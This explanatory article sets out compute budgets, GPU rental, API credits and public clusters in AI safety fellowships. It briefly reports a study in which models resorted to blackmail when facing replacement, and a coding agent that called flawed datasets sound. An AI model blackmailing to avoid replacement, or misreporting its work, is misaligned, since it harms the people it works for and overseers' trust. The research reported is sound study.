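# Compute budgets and model access in AI safety fellowships

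## What safety fellows need computing for

An AI safety fellowship is a program, roughly three to six months long, in which a researcher, often new to the field, receives a stipend to work on the risks of advanced AI under an experienced mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London, asks for 40 hours a week over 12 weeks. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Its winter 2026 cohort had 87 fellows and over 50 mentors (MATS, 2026). The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships, and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship.

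Besides a stipend, these programs commonly pay for the computing resources, or "compute", that fellows' experiments use. A program's compute budget is the money or credits it sets aside for compute and related research costs.

### What an empirical fellow does in a week

Empirical fellows run experiments on AI models, mostly language models, which take in text and produce text. According to Boyd Kane, a MATS fellow from January to March 2026, he and his teammate met their mentors for just under an hour every Thursday morning to show their latest experiments and plan the next ones. They spent the days between meetings running those experiments, and nearly every kind of run costs money.

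The simplest thing a fellow does is send a model a question and record the answer. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Providers bill it by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or part of one ("unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able"), and they count the question as well as the reply. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so fellows repeat the question until the pattern is clear. Some experiments also need long exchanges. Anthropic describes a project in which fellows placed 16 models in simulated corporate offices where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several companies resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. One trial like this uses far more tokens than a single short question.

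Other experiments change the model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand customer-service replies that teach it a company's tone. This changes the model's parameters, or weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A fellow who fine-tunes starts from a model whose developer has already paid for pre-training, in which the model learns from scratch, typically by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as the most compute-intensive stage of a model's development.

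Reinforcement learning (RL) is another kind of training, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. For example, the model writes computer programs, an automatic test runs them, and training makes programs like the successful ones more likely. RL tends to take a lot of computing because the model has to generate every attempt before it can learn from it.

Fellows also study models' internals. To answer a question, a model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which can show something about how it reached the answer. Anthropic's fellows developed and released a method that partly traces the internal steps behind a particular output.

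Fellows also need computing to generate data and grade model outputs. In another project that Anthropic describes, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those sequences acquired the same preference, but only when both had started from the same base model. This experiment requires inference to generate the numbers, fine-tuning to train the student, and more inference to test the student's preferences. When there are too many answers for a person to read, a second model, called the judge, scores them, so researchers pay both to generate each answer and to grade it.

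Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code for a researcher, now do much of the programming for this work. A fellow might ask one to plot last night's results or set up a whole experiment. Kane used agents for all his coding and settled on running two at a time, each on a different experiment. The agents also run on language models, so their inference adds to the cost.

### What programs supply

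GPU time is the most obvious thing for a fellowship to provide. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip first designed for computer graphics that suits AI because it performs very many calculations in parallel. Researchers rent GPUs from cloud companies by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU rented for one hour. Renting eight GPUs for three hours comes to 24 GPU-hours, and under an ordinary rental, idle time counts too.

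Programs also give fellows API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through an application programming interface (API). An API lets one piece of software call on another, so a fellow's script can send 400 questions over the internet to a model on its provider's machines and collect the replies. Outsiders can ordinarily use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through the developer's interface or a reseller, because the developer keeps the parameters. A fellow who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access.

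A fellow can download an open-weight model and run it directly. This makes white-box access possible, meaning the ability to read and change the model's parameters and activations. One such model is Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists an independent evaluation of it among earlier fellows' work. To use a downloaded model, a fellow needs GPUs with enough memory to hold it, software that serves its answers at a reasonable speed, and storage that remains after the GPU rental ends. Kane kept his datasets and saved models on a two-terabyte network drive and attached rented machines to it when he needed them. This infrastructure for open-weight models is a third provision, less visible than the first two because its cost is often included in the GPU bill.

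The fourth, access inside an AI company, is rare. It could let a fellow test a model before its release or read the activations of a closed model. Even the companies' own fellowships mostly don't provide it. OpenAI (2026) promises fellows API credits but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic told applicants to an earlier cohort that fellows would primarily use external infrastructure.

### One project, from first test to final result

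A hypothetical project, similar in design to published ones, shows what a compute budget is spent on. Researchers have found that a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Suppose a fellow wants to measure this effect in three open-weight models and test whether a second round of fine-tuning, on good advice, removes it.

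On the first day, the fellow needs almost no computing. She puts a few questions to the unaltered models through an API to see what normal answers look like. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used eight open-ended questions for such tests, including "hey, I'm bored" and one about what the model would do as world leader. Eight replies use a few thousand tokens.

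Next she needs training data. Sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations already exist, and using one is nearly free if it suits her question. Otherwise, she has a large model write, say, 5,000 medical questions with subtly wrong answers and 5,000 with correct ones. At 300 tokens each, that is three million tokens, again paid for with API credits. She should then read a good sample herself. Kane found that his coding agent would report a dataset as sound when he read the texts and saw that they did not display the intended trait, or only talked about it. She would have to regenerate a dataset like that and pay for the tokens again.

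A fellow fine-tuning a model on her first GPU will probably use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ (of size $d \times r$) and $A$ (of size $r \times k$), and the tuned model uses $W_0 + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 32, training adjusts $32 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 262{,}144$ numbers. Full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million, or 64 times as many. LoRA therefore saves a great deal of memory, which is a large part of why one GPU can be enough. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which used LoRA at this rank, a single fine-tuning run took roughly 20 to 75 minutes on one data-center GPU, depending on model size.

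The tuned model then answers the eight questions. *Semantic Containment* sampled 50 answers to each, or 400 per condition, and our fellow does the same on the GPU she has already rented. She goes back to the API for grading. *Semantic Containment* used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its judge. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and limited each verdict to 20 tokens and each answer to 600, so almost all the tokens she pays for in grading are input.

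One run proves little, because the result might be a fluke of that model, topic or random starting point, and there is no comparison with harmless data. So she repeats it with three models, three topics, a bad and a good version of the advice for each topic, and three random starting points, which makes 54 runs. The 27 models that she trained on bad advice then go through the repair training, bringing the total to 81 runs. If each run takes 20 to 75 minutes, the training needs 27 to about 101 GPU-hours. The runs also yield 32,400 answers. At 600 tokens each, these would come to 19.4 million tokens for her GPUs to generate and the judge to evaluate. The individual steps are no harder than they were on the first day, but repeating them so many times uses up a compute budget.

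She may also want to see what changed inside the models. One way is a persona vector, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, defines as a difference between two averages. The researcher collects answers that show a trait and answers that do not, averages the model's activations over each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

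If tuning on bad advice has pushed the model's activations in the direction of $v$, she has a sign of the trait that does not depend on the judge. She can also add a negative multiple of $v$ to the activations during inference and check whether harmful answers become rarer. Both tests require GPU time on an open-weight model, because black-box access would not let her read or change the activations.

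Her paper will report the 81 runs, but perhaps not much about the failed ones before them. Kane would like papers to declare all the compute they used, including for early experiments. His own project shows why the total might be much more than the compute behind the published results. His team spent about five of its 12 weeks on small exploratory experiments, while most teams, as far as he could tell, spent two at most. He also repeated several mistakes in setting up runs and had to redo those runs.

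Compute spending can continue after the program ends. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the paper that came out of that project, lists Kane as leading the responses to reviewers. In the invented project, a reviewer's request for a fourth model would add 27 runs, a third of the original number. MATS arranges compute funding for fellows it accepts into a 6- or 12-month extension.

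### Why programs pay

The programs' calls for applications list computing as a benefit without explaining why fellows need it, but two reasons seem likely. First, fellows will often lack access to a university cluster or an employer's GPUs, because of how they are chosen. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, earlier papers or experience in machine learning, and MATS says that it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. Second, the programs want results quickly. OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output from a fellowship of under five months, and a fellow who had to spend the first month applying for a computing grant would struggle to finish. Programs outside the AI companies and Berkeley provide computing too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a paper on training language models to contradict their own beliefs, acknowledges compute and funding from LASR Labs,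 a research program in London.

After MATS, Kane concluded that serious work needs funding. He had thought that, if the program turned him down, he could pay for the same sort of experiments from his salary, but he came to judge this "largely not possible".

That is one fellow's judgment, and it may partly reflect his background. Kane had a master's degree in computer science and robotics and had written software for satellites, but by his own account he had never used a GPU before MATS, so his original expectation was a beginner's guess. Engineers in Cape Town, where he lives, may also earn less than those in San Francisco. He concedes that he and his teammate could have been a lot more stringent, so a careful person spending her own money might have managed with less. His account does seem to show that a newcomer can badly underestimate the cost of a full project. Whether anyone could pay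 for one from a salary depends heavily on the experiment, since almost anyone could afford the first day of the invented project.

### Fellows who need little computing

Many fellows run no experiments on models. MATS has separate tracks for theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and founding organizations. A fellow who works out a proof, compares national AI laws or interviews officials needs only a laptop and perhaps a chatbot subscription.

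The Astra Fellowship's empirical stream offers a compute budget. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* lists the same stipend and dates, but offers money for travel to workshops and conferences instead. Former fellows of that stream have done work that seems to have had little use for GPUs, such as briefing senior officials on how to verify AI agreements and helping to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

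MATS distinguishes less sharply between technical and non-technical tracks, giving the non-technical ones half the compute ceiling. A governance fellow can therefore test a claim about models before building a policy argument on it. Many fellows on the non-technical tracks probably spend far less than the ceiling, though.

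## How much the programs provide

For winter 2027, MATS offers technical fellows a compute budget of up to $16,000 a month and non-technical fellows up to $8,000. According to Kane, the budget a year earlier was $1,000 a week. Anthropic offers about $15,000 a month to fellows starting in January 2027, and Constellation offers up to $15,000 a month in the empirical stream of its Astra Fellowship. OpenAI has promised its fellows API credits but has not announced an amount.

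### Putting the offers on one scale

These monthly figures aren't quite comparable, because MATS counts four weeks as a month. It pays a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for 12 weeks, and advertises it as $6,400 a month. If the compute ceiling of $16,000 a month uses the same four-week month, it comes to $4,000 a week, or $48,000 for the whole program. With calendar months, it would be about $3,690 a week, or $44,300 in all.

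The autumn 2026 terms support reading "a month" as four weeks. MATS announced $8,000 a month for a ten-week program. Opportunities for Youth (2026), a website that lists fellowships and scholarships, put the total at $20,000, which is $2,000 a week, or $8,000 every four weeks.

Anthropic and Constellation give the length of their programs in months, so the calendar month seems the right unit for them. Their $15,000 a month is then about $3,460 a week (15,000 × 12 ÷ 52). MATS's technical ceiling is only 7 percent higher than this as stated, but 16 percent higher per week.

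| Program and start | Announced compute per fellow | Length | Compute per week | Compute, whole program | Stipend, whole program | Compute per dollar of stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | about $10,000 a month, pooled | 6 months | $2,310 | $60,000 | $54,600 | $1.10 |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | about $15,000 a month | 4 months | $3,460 | $60,000 | $66,700 | $0.90 |
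| Anthropic, January 2027 | about $15,000 a month | 4 months | $3,460 | $60,000 | – | – |
| MATS, June 2026, as first announced | $12,000 in all | 12 weeks | $1,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $0.80 |
| MATS, September 2026 | $8,000 a month | 10 weeks | $2,000 | $20,000 | $12,500 | $1.60 |
| MATS, January 2027, technical | up to $16,000 a month | 12 weeks | $4,000 | $48,000 | $19,200 | $2.50 |
| MATS, January 2027, non-technical | up to $8,000 a month | 12 weeks | $2,000 | $24,000 | $19,200 | $1.25 |
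| Constellation, Astra Fellowship, September 2026 | up to $15,000 a month | 5 months | $3,460 | $75,000 | $42,000 | $1.79 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | API credits, no amount | under 5 months | – | – | – | – |

MATS gives fellows the largest weekly compute budget, but its program is short. Over a whole fellowship, the Astra Fellowship's empirical fellows can spend over 50% more than MATS's technical fellows.

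### How MATS's budget grew

The table leaves out MATS's winter 2026 cohort because its figure comes from Kane, not MATS. He put the budget at $1,000 per fellow per week, or $12,000 over the program. He later added a note that the next cohort would get $2,000 a week, to encourage more ambitious projects. But MATS's call for applications to that cohort, summer 2026, offered $12,000 for 12 weeks, which is still $1,000 a week. *Applying to MATS*, a guide for prospective applicants, also gives $12,000.

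The dates probably explain the difference. Applications for summer 2026 closed on January 18, when Kane's program had barely begun, and he wrote his account after it ended. MATS could easily have raised the budget in between. Its call for autumn applications, due June 7, already advertised the equivalent of $2,000 a week. So the summer fellows most likely had $24,000 each, twice the amount in the summer call, although the only direct evidence is one line that a former fellow added to a post.

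For winter 2027, MATS has again doubled the weekly compute budget for technical fellows, to $4,000. Non-technical fellows will still get $2,000, the autumn rate for all fellows. The budget for technical fellows will therefore have quadrupled in a year. Stipends have risen only 28 percent, from $1,250 a week in the summer 2026 call to $1,600.

The latest doubling is a little less certain because MATS changed its wording. In autumn it announced a compute budget of $8,000 a month, and for winter it announced one of "up to" $16,000. If fellows now have to justify the larger sums, the typical fellow's budget may not have doubled. But the new wording may make little difference, since the older budget was not a strict limit either. Kane and his teammate, for example, asked for $3,000 on top of theirs.

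### Why Anthropic's total stayed the same

Anthropic planned its first cohort as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, each with about $10,000 a month for compute. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, it offered about $15,000 a month for four months. The monthly budget rose by half, but the total for a full-length fellowship stayed at about $60,000. A fellow on the newer terms can run more experiments at once, but can't pay for more overall unless prices fall.

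However, the two totals don't cover quite the same things. The original $10,000 also had to cover "human data" (work by people who write, label or rate material for an experiment) and other research costs. Anthropic's 2026 posting offers about $15,000 a month for compute and mentions other research expenses separately, so the money for GPUs and APIs alone has probably grown somewhat.

### Where a weekly figure misleads

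Fellows are unlikely to spend their compute budget evenly, so dividing it by the number of weeks can mislead. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows usually spend the early weeks settling in and refining or rethinking their first project idea. If a technical fellow in winter 2027 does this for three weeks, uses hardly any compute in that time, and has spent the full $48,000 by the end of the program, she will have averaged about $5,300 a week over the other nine weeks.

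Whether a program has announced a ceiling or an average also matters. Constellation has described the Astra Fellowship's budget both ways. In the call for the empirical stream, it offers "up to" $15,000 a month, and on the program's main page, *Astra Fellowship*, it offers about $15,000 per empirical fellow per month. If the figure is a ceiling, no fellow can spend more than $75,000 in five months, and the average may be far lower. If it is an average, some fellows can spend more as long as others spend less.

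The $10,000 a month for each fellow in Anthropic's first cohort was clearly an average, because the fellows shared the money. With 10 to 15 fellows, the pool was $100,000 to $150,000 a month. A fellow training a model with RL could have spent $30,000 in one month if two others were writing up their results and spent nothing. Under a personal limit of $10,000, the same fellow would have had to wait or run a smaller experiment.

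Fellows can also increase a project's budget by working together. At $1,000 a week each, Kane and his teammate had $24,000 for their project before they asked for more. A fellow working alone on an equally expensive project would have started with $12,000.

Part-time fellows could have more compute per hour of work than full-time fellows. MATS lets some exceptionally strong candidates work 20 hours a week instead of 40 and reduces their stipend in proportion, but it gives no such rule for compute. At the winter 2027 ceiling, a full-time technical fellow can spend $100 on compute per hour of work. A half-time fellow with the same ceiling could spend $200 per hour.

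The whole-program totals leave out the MATS extension, which lasts 6 to 12 months. In its summer 2026 call, MATS reported that about 75 percent of fellows continue into it. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $7,680 a month during the extension and "continued compute support", but doesn't specify an amount of compute. If the $16,000 monthly ceiling carried over, even a six-month extension would add up to about $96,000, twice the budget of the main program. MATS hasn't committed to that rate, so a fellow who plans to stay for the extension should probably ask about the compute budget before deciding what to attempt in the first 12 weeks.

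### Offers without an amount, and a much smaller one

Besides the API credits, OpenAI promises fellows "other resources as appropriate" and refers applicants to the application form for details of compensation. Its earlier $150,000 Superalignment Fellowship for graduate students consisted of a $75,000 stipend and $75,000 for compute and research (superalignment was OpenAI's word for aligning AI systems much smarter than people). That split is a poor guide to the current program, which has a different purpose and offers fellows mentors and a workspace.

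Anthropic has also announced a "dedicated compute budget" for each participant in its new Residency, without stating the amount. The program lasts six weeks to six months and is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. Anthropic will pay them the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. To match a resident's pay at the lower end, the compute budget would have to be about $29,000 a month, nearly twice what Anthropic offers its fellows.

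Smaller programs may mention compute only in passing. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs a two-month summer fellowship near Harvard, has advertised a stipend of $8,000 and unspecified "compute resources". *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship Winter 2027* (Saeed, 2026) advertises a stipend of £10,000 for a ten-week program in Cambridge, England. A stipend is a poor guide to the compute budget, so applicants with expensive projects would need to ask such programs how much they can spend on compute.

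The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, for doctoral students who study how AI systems cooperate, includes $7,000 a year for conferences and compute together. A student who went to no conferences would have about $135 a week for compute. A MATS technical fellow spending at the winter 2027 ceiling could use the whole $7,000 in under two weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, since a doctoral student may also have a university's machines to use, and the fellowship supplements a doctorate that someone else pays for.

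### Compute compared with stipends

In the summer 2026 call, MATS offered 80 cents of compute for every dollar of stipend. By autumn this had risen to $1.60, because MATS had doubled the weekly compute budget and left the weekly stipend at $1,250. For technical fellows in winter 2027, it is $2.50.

At Anthropic, by contrast, compute has fallen relative to the stipend. Its first fellows had about $1.10 of compute per dollar of stipend, and those who started in May or July 2026 had about 90 cents. Monthly compute grew by half, but the weekly stipend grew by 83 percent, from $2,100 to $3,850. The newer stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, more than the compute budget.

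The ratio of compute to stipend may have fallen further. Anthropic offers $4,615 a week, about $20,000 a month, to economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027. If it pays safety fellows the same, they will get 75 cents of compute for each dollar of stipend.

Anthropic's fellows and empirical fellows in the Astra Fellowship both get $15,000 a month for compute. Astra provides more compute per dollar of stipend, $1.79, only because Constellation pays a stipend of $8,400 a month, about half of Anthropic's. The ratio shows how a program divides its money between stipends and compute, but the compute budget itself is a better guide to which experiments a fellow can run.

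The ratio is an imperfect measure even of that division, because a program may spend more on a person than the stipend. MATS also pays for housing, travel and weekday meals. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative has offered up to $2,500 a month to fellows it doesn't provide with a room, which gives a rough idea of what housing is worth. Adding that amount to the winter 2027 stipend lowers MATS's ratio for technical fellows from 2.5 to about 1.8, close to the Astra Fellowship's. Including meals and travel would lower it further.

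### What a whole cohort could cost

MATS didn't announce how many fellows it would take in its autumn 2026 call, so any total cost is hypothetical. If it took 120, compared with 87 in winter 2026, their compute budgets of $20,000 each would total $2.4 million. The same amount would pay the $12,500 autumn stipend for 192 people.

MATS could not necessarily have had 192 more fellows by spending the $2.4 million on stipends instead, because many of them couldn't do empirical work without compute. Giving each new fellow the standard compute budget as well as the stipend would cost $32,500 per person, so $2.4 million would pay for 73 more people, before housing and food. They would also need mentors. If mentors are harder to find than money, a larger compute budget may be one of the few ways a program can spend more on research without admitting more people.

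At the winter 2027 rates, the same 120 fellows could spend up to $5.76 million if all were technical, or $4.8 million if a third were non-technical. MATS now runs three programs a year, so its annual total could be considerably higher.

Anthropic's program has involved similar sums. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. The terms for the first cohort and for 2026 both work out to a compute budget of $60,000 per fellow for a full-length fellowship, so the budgets for 200 such fellowships would total about $12 million. This figure is rough because cohorts in between may have had different terms, and some fellows may have left early or stayed on.

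These totals add up what fellows were or will be allowed to spend. MATS, Anthropic and Constellation don't report what earlier cohorts spent in their calls for applications. Kane reports that a few fellows who ran RL experiments in winter 2026 each spent $40,000 or more over three months, more than three times the program's standard budget of $12,000 per fellow. Fellows who write about policy presumably spent very little, so a cohort's total spending could be close to its budget even if hardly any individual fellow's was.

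## How fellows obtain and spend the money

A fellow can receive a compute budget as a personal allowance, a share of a pool, a grant to her project, reimbursement for what she has already spent, or time on a cluster (a group of connected machines shared by many researchers). The arrangement affects who must approve an experiment, how long she waits to run it, and who pays if it costs more than she expected.

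### Allowances, pools and grants

MATS gives each fellow an allowance but keeps control of the accounts. According to MATS's job advertisement *Compute Administrator (Berkeley)*, updated in May 2026, the administrator adds funds to fellows' accounts on GPU and API platforms, manages usage limits, tracks each fellow's spending and sends budget alerts. Fellows who need more can ask for it, as Kane and his teammate did to get their extra $3,000.

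MATS doesn't advertise a response time for these requests, but its administrators take turns being on call at weekends, so a fellow who runs out of credit on the Saturday before a conference deadline has someone to ask. Since MATS funds the accounts, it probably pays when an experiment costs more than expected. The fellow risks running out of credit in the middle of a run and having to resume it later or start again.

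When fellows share a pool, one fellow's costly mistake leaves less money for the others. If one of ten fellows had wasted $9,000 under Anthropic's launch terms, the other nine would have had $1,000 less each, on average. Anthropic didn't announce who would settle competing claims on the pool, though mentors or program staff presumably would. More recently, Anthropic has told applicants only that fellows receive monthly funding for compute, so it may have stopped pooling the money.

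At SPAR, a part-time remote program that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months, each project can apply for a grant of up to $30,000 for expenses such as compute and API access. Mentors propose the projects and choose who joins them, so they probably also apply for the grant. A SPAR team with a fixed grant has less money per person as it grows, unlike MATS fellows who work together, who each bring their own allowance. If the grant runs out, the team presumably has to find more money or stop early. SPAR doesn't tell mentors how long a grant decision takes, so a fellow choosing between projects would benefit from asking whether the mentor already has the grant.

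BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reimburses participants in its Technical AI Safety Project Sprint for experiment costs. Participants first submit a proposal, which usually takes under 15 minutes to write. BlueDot typically replies within five working days and states in writing exactly what it will cover. Participants then pay for the experiment and claim the money back. BlueDot processes most claims within five working days.

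BlueDot expects most grants to be $50 to $100 for a first experiment, then up to $500 if the results are promising. Participants apply separately for each stage. BlueDot tells them to count only on what it has confirmed, so a participant who spends $130 after getting approval for $100 should expect to pay the other $30. It doesn't usually cover subscriptions such as Claude Pro or Cursor, so participants may also have to pay for their own coding agents. BlueDot suggests that while they wait for a decision, they read more of the literature or run small experiments on the free GPU in Google Colab, an online programming service.

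### Shared and public clusters

On a free cluster, a fellow receives GPU-hours instead of money, so an experiment can't leave her with an unexpected bill. But she may have to wait for admission, and then her jobs may have to wait in a queue. MATS has its own cluster, and its staff help fellows open accounts and submit jobs. Fellows in short programs would find most other clusters hard to use.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, runs a free cluster of 256 A100s (older Nvidia data-center GPUs) for machine learning safety research, but it has had little room for new users such as fellows. According to the center's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, it was not taking applications in early 2025, and the form was primarily for professors. By September 2025, the center was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic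 funder.

The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* requires researchers who already have access to its cluster to submit each new project to the center's staff, and it excludes work that makes AI more capable in general. A fellow who uses the cluster through her mentor might therefore need a new approval if she changes her research question.

In the United States, researchers can also apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation coordinates. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. For an ordinary research allocation, the applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, including a detailed calculation of the computing the project needs. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee matches successful proposals to machines, sometimes changing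 the amount. The decision can take three months, and setting up access to the machine takes another one to three weeks. A MATS fellow who applied on the first day of the 12-week program might finish it before she could run anything.

The pilot's start-up route is more realistic. Reviewers decide within two weeks, and the researcher can then use one resource for up to three months to learn how it works and estimate the needs of a larger project. However, everyone on a NAIRR project must work through an eligible organization physically based in the United States, which rules out fellows working through one in London. These terms may change soon. According to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, the foundation announced in September 2026 that a new center would move suitable parts of the pilot into permanent infrastructure.

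The British equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists three ways to apply. A fellow would most likely apply through Gateway, which is open to first-time users and has no closing date. Rapid Access gives small and medium-sized organizations up to 20,000 GPU-hours to develop products. Innovator offered research teams 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours but closed to applications in January 2026.

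UKRI, the public body that runs the Gateway route, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months in its call *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. That is enough to keep four or five GPUs running day and night, and about 99 times the upper estimate of 101 GPU-hours for training in the invented project on bad medical advice. A project that has used over 90 percent of its hours can make one request for 50 percent more.

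UKRI estimates that successful applicants wait a month for access. It allocates hours every two weeks and gives priority to strong applications from people who haven't used the service before. When there are too many good applications, it chooses partly at random, and those who miss out have to apply again. A fellow who applied on the first day of a 12-week program and succeeded on her first try would have about eight weeks left when her access began.

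A fellow on a 12-week stipend probably couldn't apply to lead a three-month project herself, because the project lead must have a contract with an eligible organization that lasts longer than the project. A mentor with a permanent job at a British university could lead it instead, ideally applying before the fellow arrives.

### One fellow's setup

Drawing on his time at MATS, Kane advises newcomers to ask the compute team in the first week for API keys to many services, with about $100 on each. An API key is a secret string of characters that a provider uses to identify which account to charge. He lists RunPod, Hyperbolic and Modal, which rent out GPUs; OpenAI and Anthropic; OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models for a 5 percent fee; and perhaps Tinker, a fine-tuning service. Credit for all seven would total about $700, less than each fellow's weekly budget in his cohort.

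Kane did most of his work on RunPod. He put his two-terabyte storage volume in one of its regions and attached a machine without a GPU, which he kept running almost all the time. He used it to edit code and to send questions to models through OpenRouter, since neither task required a GPU of his own. When he had code to test, he rented a machine with one H100, a newer Nvidia GPU than the A100. Once the code worked, he rented many machines for the full run, usually with one or two H100s each.

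All these machines read their datasets from the same volume and saved their results to it, so Kane could shut each one down as soon as it finished, without copying anything first. He also prepared a container, a package of preinstalled software, so he didn't have to set up each new machine by hand.

He divided the work using Weights & Biases, an online service for tracking experiments. He listed the settings he wanted to compare and entered the same command on every machine. The service then sent each machine a run, recorded the result and sent the machine another run. In the invented project, the fellow could do the same for her first 54 runs, using as many GPUs as she could rent.

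### Two GPUs overnight or 32 before lunch

At first, Kane ran experiments overnight while he slept. Then he realized that he could use 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of two GPUs for eight hours. Both use 16 GPU-hours, so they cost the same if the price per GPU-hour is the same. With results in half an hour, a fellow can correct a mistake and rerun the whole experiment the same morning.

In practice, the larger number of GPUs costs a little more, because each machine takes time to start. Suppose an experiment needs $W$ GPU-hours of work, the fellow divides it evenly among $n$ GPUs, and each GPU needs $s$ hours to get ready. If the provider charges for that time too, then

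$$\text{wait} = \frac{W}{n} + s \qquad\qquad \text{GPU-hours billed} = W + ns$$

Kane's container added two to six minutes to every start. With a six-minute delay, the bill is 16.2 GPU-hours with two GPUs and 19.2 with 32, or 19 percent more. Most fellows would gladly accept that increase to wait 36 minutes instead of eight hours. With 320 GPUs, the wait would fall to nine minutes, but the bill would rise to 48 GPU-hours because each machine would spend twice as long starting up as working.

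Kane's method suits an experiment made up of many separate runs, such as 32 half-hour runs. A single 16-hour training run can't be split this way because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Several GPUs can share the work within a step, but they have to keep exchanging results, so 32 GPUs will rarely finish 32 times as fast.

Some runs also have to wait for others. The fellow in the invented project can't begin the 27 repair runs until she has the models trained on bad advice. If every run takes 75 minutes, 54 GPUs would complete the first stage in 75 minutes and the second in another 75. Renting 81 GPUs, one for every run, wouldn't save any time.

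She might not find 54 GPUs anyway. RunPod requires a GPU to be in the same data center as its storage volume, and Kane sometimes couldn't get a machine with eight H100s there and had to look for smaller ones. He always got some GPUs, but occasionally too few for all his runs at once. The shortage went beyond RunPod. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out". The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a call for proposals to build local computing facilities, warns that rental prices are rising and that access may become unreliable. A fellow who stays for three months has little reason to buy machines, but a program with several cohorts a year could keep them in use.

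Using many GPUs at once also makes some mistakes more expensive. If an error becomes visible after ten minutes, a fellow who is watching the experiment can stop it after using a third of a GPU-hour on two GPUs, or more than five GPU-hours on 32. This is a good reason to test on one GPU first, as Kane did. But an experiment that goes wrong while the fellow is asleep can waste all 16 GPU-hours even on two GPUs.

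### Renting a server or paying per call

With RunPod, a fellow rents a server, logs in and pays until she shuts it down. With Modal, she writes a function (a named piece of a program) on her own computer and specifies which GPU it needs. Each time she calls it, Modal finds a GPU, runs the code and charges for the time it takes. Kane estimated that Modal cost about 1.5 times as much as RunPod, but it made it trivial to run an experiment on around 50 GPUs. He used RunPod for almost all of his time at MATS, but after more experience with Modal he recommended it as the default, because he could test ideas faster and spent almost no time managing machines.

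Modal may be cheaper for someone who often leaves a server idle. Suppose a fellow rents a GPU from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. but uses it for only four hours and spends the rest of the day reading results and fixing code. She pays for nine hours, while Modal would charge her for four hours at 1.5 times the price, the equivalent of six. The two cost the same if she uses the rented GPU two-thirds of the time, so a long training run is cheaper on a server and a day of short tests is usually cheaper on Modal.

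The choice of how to run inference depends on how many answers the fellow needs. Kane found OpenRouter very convenient for trying a question on several models without writing any code. When he had many questions for an open-weight model, he preferred to run it on rented GPUs with vLLM, a program that serves many requests at once, and found this much faster and cheaper.

### How fellows lose money, and what programs do about it

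The simplest way to waste a compute budget is to leave GPUs running when they aren't needed. A fellow who leaves eight GPUs on from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday pays for 504 GPU-hours, about five times the upper estimate for all the training in the invented project. The budget alerts and usage limits at MATS should catch some of these mistakes, although an alert only helps if someone reads it in time. Kane's storage volume and cheap editing machine also helped, because they gave him little reason to keep a GPU running between experiments.

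If everything is on one volume, a mistaken command from a person or a coding agent could delete weeks of training data and saved models. Kane recommends configuring agents to ask permission before they delete files, or forbidding them to delete files at all.

Leaked API keys are another danger. A fellow might publish her code without removing her key, and anyone who finds it can spend her credit. If her account holds $100 and can't go into debt, she can lose only $100, which is one advantage of starting with small amounts on many services. MATS's administrators also manage the keys, restrict who can use which account and handle the accounts of fellows who leave. They regularly audit the platforms for security problems and possible overspending.

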